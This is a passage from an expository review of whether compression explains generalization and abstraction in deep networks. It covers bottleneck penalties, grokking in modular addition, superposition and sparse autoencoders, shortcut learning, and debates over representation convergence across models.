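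These correlations are partly expected, because the regret and the gap in loss both compare performance on unseen and seen examples, though the regret also does so at earlier stages of training. Divided by the number of examples, the regret is the average loss on examples that the network hadn't yet trained on, minus the finished network's loss on its training data. The gap is the finished network's loss on new images, minus the same training loss. The results establish that regret is a good predictor of the gap and doesn't require a separate test set. They don't show that a short description of the weights causes good generalization, and the regret doesn't measure I(X;T).

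### Compression as a training penalty

Correlations can't separate compression from everything else that varies between networks. A more direct test is to reward a network for compressing and see whether it improves. Alexander Alemi and colleagues made this practical in 2017 with the variational information bottleneck. They replaced the two terms of Tishby's objective, neither of which can be calculated for a large network, with limits that can:

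1. Make the encoder noisy. For each input x, the network calculates the centre and width of a bell curve and draws T from it, which gives p(t|x).
2. To measure prediction, let a second network forecast the label from T with probabilities q(y|t). Wrong probabilities always cost extra bits, so I(T;Y) is at least H(Y) minus the average of −log q(y|t). H(Y) is constant, so lowering the usual cross-entropy loss raises this limit.
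3. To measure compression, choose a fixed distribution r(t), usually a standard bell curve. The average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) equals I(X;T) + D(p(t)‖r(t)). The last term can't be negative, so the average is never smaller than I(X;T).
4. Add the two parts and divide by β. The loss to minimize is

average of −log q(y|t) + (1/β) × average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)).

Alemi and colleagues reported that networks trained this way made fewer errors on MNIST than networks trained with other common penalties, and that an attacker had to alter images more to fool them.

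The penalty also charges for information about the label, which the network needs. The conditional entropy bottleneck, which Ian Fischer proposed, avoids this by giving each label its own distribution r(t|y), so that the penalty limits only I(X;T|Y). In exact form the two objectives are equivalent, because

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) = I(X;T|Y) − (β − 1) I(T;Y),

but the approximations behave differently. In 2020 Fischer and Alemi reported that the conditional version made image classifiers more robust to deliberate attacks and to corruptions such as blur. Zhang and colleagues use both penalties together, arguing that a single limit on I(X;T) can't determine which information the network drops. They saw the clearest gains in classification with little training data.

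Other recent work applies the penalty to human-readable concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores an input on named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the label from those scores alone. The scores often carry extra details of the picture, which makes them misleading as explanations. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) therefore penalize the information that the concept layer holds about the input. On photographs of birds, the accuracy of one standard model rose from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent, still well below the 91.9 per cent of a network without a concept layer. On a dataset of everyday objects, the same model rose from 79.7 to 86.0 per cent with one version of the penalty. They report that the penalized models consistently do better, but on a third dataset, of animals, accuracy fell in seven of 14 comparisons.

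In *Reasoning as Compression*, Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) shorten the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Here X is the question, T the written reasoning and Y the answer. The model can still read the question while answering, so the reasoning needs to supply only what the question doesn't, and the term to maximize becomes I(T;Y|X). During training the model receives a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for each token, based on how improbable the token is under another language model. If the penalty were the same for every token, this would be an ordinary penalty on length. On five mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights rose by 1.5 percentage points on average, with reasoning about 24 per cent shorter.

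This method penalizes text by its code length, so the penalty is closer to the compression of a ZIP file than to a low I(X;T). Random words unrelated to the question would carry no information about it, but they would be penalized heavily. The training also rewards correct answers directly, so the higher accuracy need not come from the compression.

### Compression or noise

The variational penalty does more than remove information. For a unit whose bell curve has centre μ and standard deviation s, it equals

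½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

in natural units. It falls as the centre moves towards 0 and the width towards 1, so it discourages large activity and encourages noise. Either might improve a network without any help from the lower I(X;T). Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues report that Amjad and Geiger took this view, attributing the simpler and more robust representations to the variational replacement and to other techniques used with it.

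Their explanation is especially plausible for robustness. If a layer is noisy, the network can classify reliably only by placing different classes much further apart than the noise reaches. A small change to the input is then less likely to change the predicted class. Adilova and colleagues' comparison of clustering and information showed that the number of bits doesn't measure these distances.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare networks that have the same noise but differ in whether they use the penalty, and networks that reach the same I(X;T) by different means. Galliamov and colleagues tried two versions of their penalty on concept models. One estimates the information between the input and the concepts, while the other mainly rewards uncertainty in the concept scores. The two did about equally well on the bird photographs, so the gains may come from discouraging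 overconfident scores. The method also requires a probabilistic approximation, so the penalized models differ slightly in design from the originals, which could account for part of the improvement.

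## What abstractions deep networks form

A child who can count applies the concept "three" to three pencils and to three ducks. The concept doesn't depend on what the objects are, it guides the child's answers, and it works for objects the child has never counted before. Similarly, a network has formed an abstraction if part of its activity stays the same across differences that don't matter, the network uses that activity, and it carries over to new cases. We can't determine whether this has happened from the number of bits in a layer.

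Researchers have a separate test for each property. The easiest is the probe, which tries to read a feature of the input from a layer's activity. If it succeeds for many different inputs, the layer represents what they have in common, though the network may not use it. The result can also depend on how the researcher encodes the feature. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from networks trained on move lists from Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Probes gave different results when researchers coded each square relative to the player whose turn it was instead of by colour, although the two codes describe the same board.

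To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers remove or alter the part of the activity that seems to represent it and check whether the output changes as expected.

The third test is transfer, and Vafa and colleagues turned it into a procedure. For Othello, it works like this:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network a little further on a few games, each with the label of its current board.
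3. Record its predictions for other games, then repeat everything with new random labels.
4. Compare pairs of games. If two different orders of play led to the same board, the predictions should agree (the network "respects state"). If the boards differ, the predictions should often differ too (it "distinguishes state").

A network that always gave the same answer would pass the first comparison but fail the second. A network that passed both would treat the board much like a minimal sufficient statistic, keeping all the information about the position while discarding how the players reached it.

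The oldest evidence of abstraction comes from image networks. In the 2010s, researchers looked for the images that activated each unit most strongly. Units in early layers responded to edges, those in middle layers to textures, and those near the output to parts of objects or whole objects. This sequence became the standard account of deep learning. But a list of the images that most activate a unit, much like a probe, doesn't show how the network uses the unit or how the unit would respond to unfamiliar images.

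### From memorized sums to rotations

The most complete account of an abstraction in a network concerns a small arithmetic problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 epochs, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement is the grokking that Sakamoto and Sato tried to explain by clustering.

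Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network finds the answer:

1. It places each number a on a circle, by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two inputs using school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a similar formula for the sine. This adds the two angles.
3. For every possible answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
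4. It does this for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, nearly as much as the right one. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

The interventions confirmed this account. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved performance slightly. The method also works on pairs left out of the training data, but only pairs of the 113 numbers the network was trained on, because its circles have no position for any other number. The abstraction is therefore narrower than a person's idea of addition.

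Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases by tracking the loss with and without the five frequencies. The network first memorizes the training pairs. It then gradually builds the trigonometric method while the memorized answers are still in place. In the last phase, cleanup, weight decay removes the memorized answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumps only then. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorized answers acting as noise, which masks the general method until the two are about equally strong. The networks didn't grok without a penalty such as weight decay.

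Cleanup resembles Tishby's view that learning is mostly forgetting, but it doesn't support his explanation, because the network trained on all its examples at every step and so had no gradient noise from random batches. It is also a different kind of compression, in which the description of the model gets shorter. A list of the roughly 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, while a rule for modular addition takes very few. This is the clearest case of a network moving from a long description to a short one and generalizing as a result.

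Networks don't all learn the same version of the method. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that simple networks without the transformer's attention mechanism use every available frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. They also found that changing the training settings can produce different circuits. The paper proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies all these versions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which components whose starting weights happen to be favorable come to dominate during training.

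### More features than dimensions

The addition network had 128 dimensions for its inputs but needed only about ten directions for its sines and cosines. A language model has to represent far more properties than it has units. Many researchers think it does so by superposition, which means storing features as directions that aren't at right angles to one another.

A layer with two units can store three features by placing them 120 degrees apart, like the three classes in neural collapse. When only one feature is active, at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together, since a ReLU can turn the false reading into zero. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks learn such arrangements when each feature is rare.

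We can also calculate how much room a feature has. For features with directions w₁, w₂ and so on, the dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. In the example it is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, so the three features share the two dimensions equally.

Because of superposition, a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a long list of candidate features. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features, so it learns a lossy code that explains each input with few features. Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from language models, and people can easily name many of them. In 2025 Anthropic used a related tool on its model Claude 3.5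 Haiku and reported that some features represent the same concept in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in each language and replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave synonyms instead. This intervention is better evidence of what the features represent than the labels people give them.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and they gave the method lower priority. Sparse autoencoders also find features in networks with random weights. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) saw such features in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, and cite earlier reports of them. An interpretable feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text that survive a random calculation, rather than anything the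 network has learned. Ge and colleagues also found that the tool occasionally splits one concept into several features with slightly different patterns of activity, so its list of features isn't a unique inventory of a network's concepts.

### When features appear in a language model

Comparing a model with itself at different points in training partly addresses the problem of random weights, because it separates the features that training creates from those that were there at the start. Ge and colleagues did this for two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, using 32 snapshots from 143,000 training steps. They used a crosscoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder but describes all the snapshots with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each snapshot, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present at that point in training.

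Features that existed at the start weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and lasted for most of the remaining snapshots. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognize a repeated sequence and help continue it mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features generally peaked later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features whose complexity another language model rated).

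The researchers tested whether the smaller model uses its features on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features marking the phrase between the noun and the verb came later. Removing a few dozen of the most important features ruined performance, and keeping only those restored it.

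*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar change in Pythia's features. Those that form early in training respond to particular tokens, while later ones respond to grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continues after accuracy has stopped improving. The crosscoders lost some information, but replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions mostly raised its loss by less than 0.2.

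Before step 1,000, the loss falls quickly although few new features form. Ge and colleagues found that the models were learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, much like the statistics Shannon used to generate imitation English. They call this stage statistical learning and the next feature learning, and consider the two deeply consistent with Tishby's fitting and compression phases.

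Ge and colleagues' result resembles a compression phase only loosely, because they measured the total dimensionality of all the features, not information about the input. This total fell around the turning point and then rose, reaching about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Henry Conklin and colleagues estimated the information in Pythia models and found that the one with 6.9 billion weights was still expanding late in training. It had been forming new features for most of training, so a model can apparently build abstractions without entering a compression phase.

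### Good predictions from the wrong rule

A network that tells swans from bears by colour, and so fails on polar bears, has learned a shortcut. In a well-known 2019 demonstration, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed image networks a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The networks tended to answer "elephant", whereas people said "cat". Texture had been good enough for classifying the training photographs. Such a rule can pass the first two tests, because a probe will find the texture and an intervention will show that the network relies on it. Only new cases reveal the problem. Shortcuts are also a problem for the claim that compression yields understanding, since a shortcut may describe the training data more briefly than the intended rule does.

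In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planets' positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation it predicted) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them.

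The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions, and the program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

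The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the orbit of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions contain little information about m₂. But this can't explain why the formulas got the effect of distance wrong. The network also did badly at learning simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for similar ones.

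A predictor this accurate could compress orbits extremely well, using the arithmetic coding described earlier. It must have found regularities in the paths, but not in the forces behind them. This doesn't show that the network understood nothing, because Kepler didn't know the law of gravity either, and his laws are the standard example of understanding through compression. The experiment does show that a network can compress one kind of data very well without learning the concepts needed for the next question. By Chaitin's measure, the network wasn't even a good theory, because the program that simulated the orbits was far shorter.

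The Othello results suggest that such networks learn which next moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. The moves they ranked highest were legal about 90 per cent of the time. But on the test with random labels, the transformer trained on Othello was no better at treating identical boards alike than one that started from random weights (0.70 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at distinguishing different boards (0.62 compared with 0.84). Networks tended to merge boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some squares wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves.

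The bottleneck objective would favour such merging if Y were only the set of legal moves. The network's abstraction suited its training task, but the test depended on the whole board. Networks that did better on the two measures were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as deciding which colour has more discs. How well a compressed representation transfers to new tasks therefore depends on how much of the future Y includes.

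### The same picture from two different networks

Even perfect outputs don't reveal how a network is organized. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs the pixel's colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The second has the same design, but it started with random weights and was trained with SGD to reproduce the picture.

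One can draw the activity of every unit in such networks as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units form a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network may open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organization fractured, because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because unrelated things affect each other.

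Since the outputs match, no measure based on predictions can tell the two networks apart, including the length of a compressed file. But a network that stores the two halves of a face separately probably needs a longer description than one that stores one half and reflects it. This supports a version of the compression claim that counts the model's own length, and it is a reason not to judge understanding by predictive compression alone.

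It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. The network was trained on one picture, and nothing in its training rewarded being able to produce others, whereas Picbreeder's users had spent generations choosing pictures that could turn into new ones. Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models includes an old example from GPT-3, released in 2020. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted ten animals when asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, so it hadn't fully separated counting from the things it counted. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become subtler or disappear in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder may remain. The skull shows that this is possible, but only interventions or transfer tests on those larger models could confirm it. They also don't claim that every use of SGD must lead to disorder.

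### Whether different networks reach the same abstractions

If compression leads to understanding because it uncovers the structure of the world, different networks should arrive at similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that we see only the shadows of ideal forms. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, when it was clear that larger models did better at many tasks but not why.

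To compare a language model with an image model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the image model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models. One reason they suggest is that the more tasks a network must solve, the fewer representations can serve them all.

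They also show that, in an idealized world, certain learners end up with a representation in which the similarity of two events a and b is

log (p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))) + a constant.

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance, and its average is the mutual information. Arranging colours by this measure gives a layout close to human perception, whether the statistics come from pixels or from text. Huh and colleagues accept that convergence has limits. For example, a picture can show whether an apple is red or green, which the word "apple" doesn't specify.

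Two studies from 2026 reduced the claim considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the models. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and they rise with the number of units per layer. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis each time. If τ is a score that shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time, the corrected score is

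(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if that is negative. For a measure of the overall arrangement, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The models agree on which things are close together but not on the distances, so Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis about shared neighbourhoods.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the neighbourhoods match only roughly. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, and some may be quite different from it because nothing closer is available. When the researchers searched among 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. That is still far above chance, but pairs of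 models for the same kind of data kept an overlap of at least 35 per cent in the larger collections. With millions of candidates, an image model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches it with captions naming the same make. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers enlarged the neighbourhood to cover the nearest 1 per cent again.

So the models share broad categories but organize the details differently. Longer captions improved the match between vision and language models only up to 100–250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the text doesn't fully explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models don't continue the original trend when reasoning and knowledge tests are used to measure their ability. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that selecting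 images by how closely vision models agree on them can also change how well vision and language models match.

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* nevertheless claims that models are converging on the structure of language. Its directional measure starts from an item, steps to the item's neighbours in one model, then to their neighbours in the other, and checks whether the original item is among them. It was in 57.7 per cent of cases when the first step used the language model, and in 56.6 per cent when it used the image model. The difference had the expected sign in 530 of 638 pairs of models, but it is tiny, and the paper's own simulations show that it can arise because one set of points is more tightly packed than the other. The study also didn't follow any model through training, so it didn't observe movement towards language. It used 1,024 captioned pictures, too few to test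 the fine detail on which Koepke and colleagues found that models disagree.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that matching representations don't settle what the representations are about. Dretske's example of a horse mistaken for a cow on a dark night raises the same problem. If two networks both respond to cows and to horses in bad light, their neighbourhoods may match perfectly, and we still won't know whether either network represents cows. The paper suggests looking at how a network uses its representations in a task, which again calls for interventions and transfer tests.
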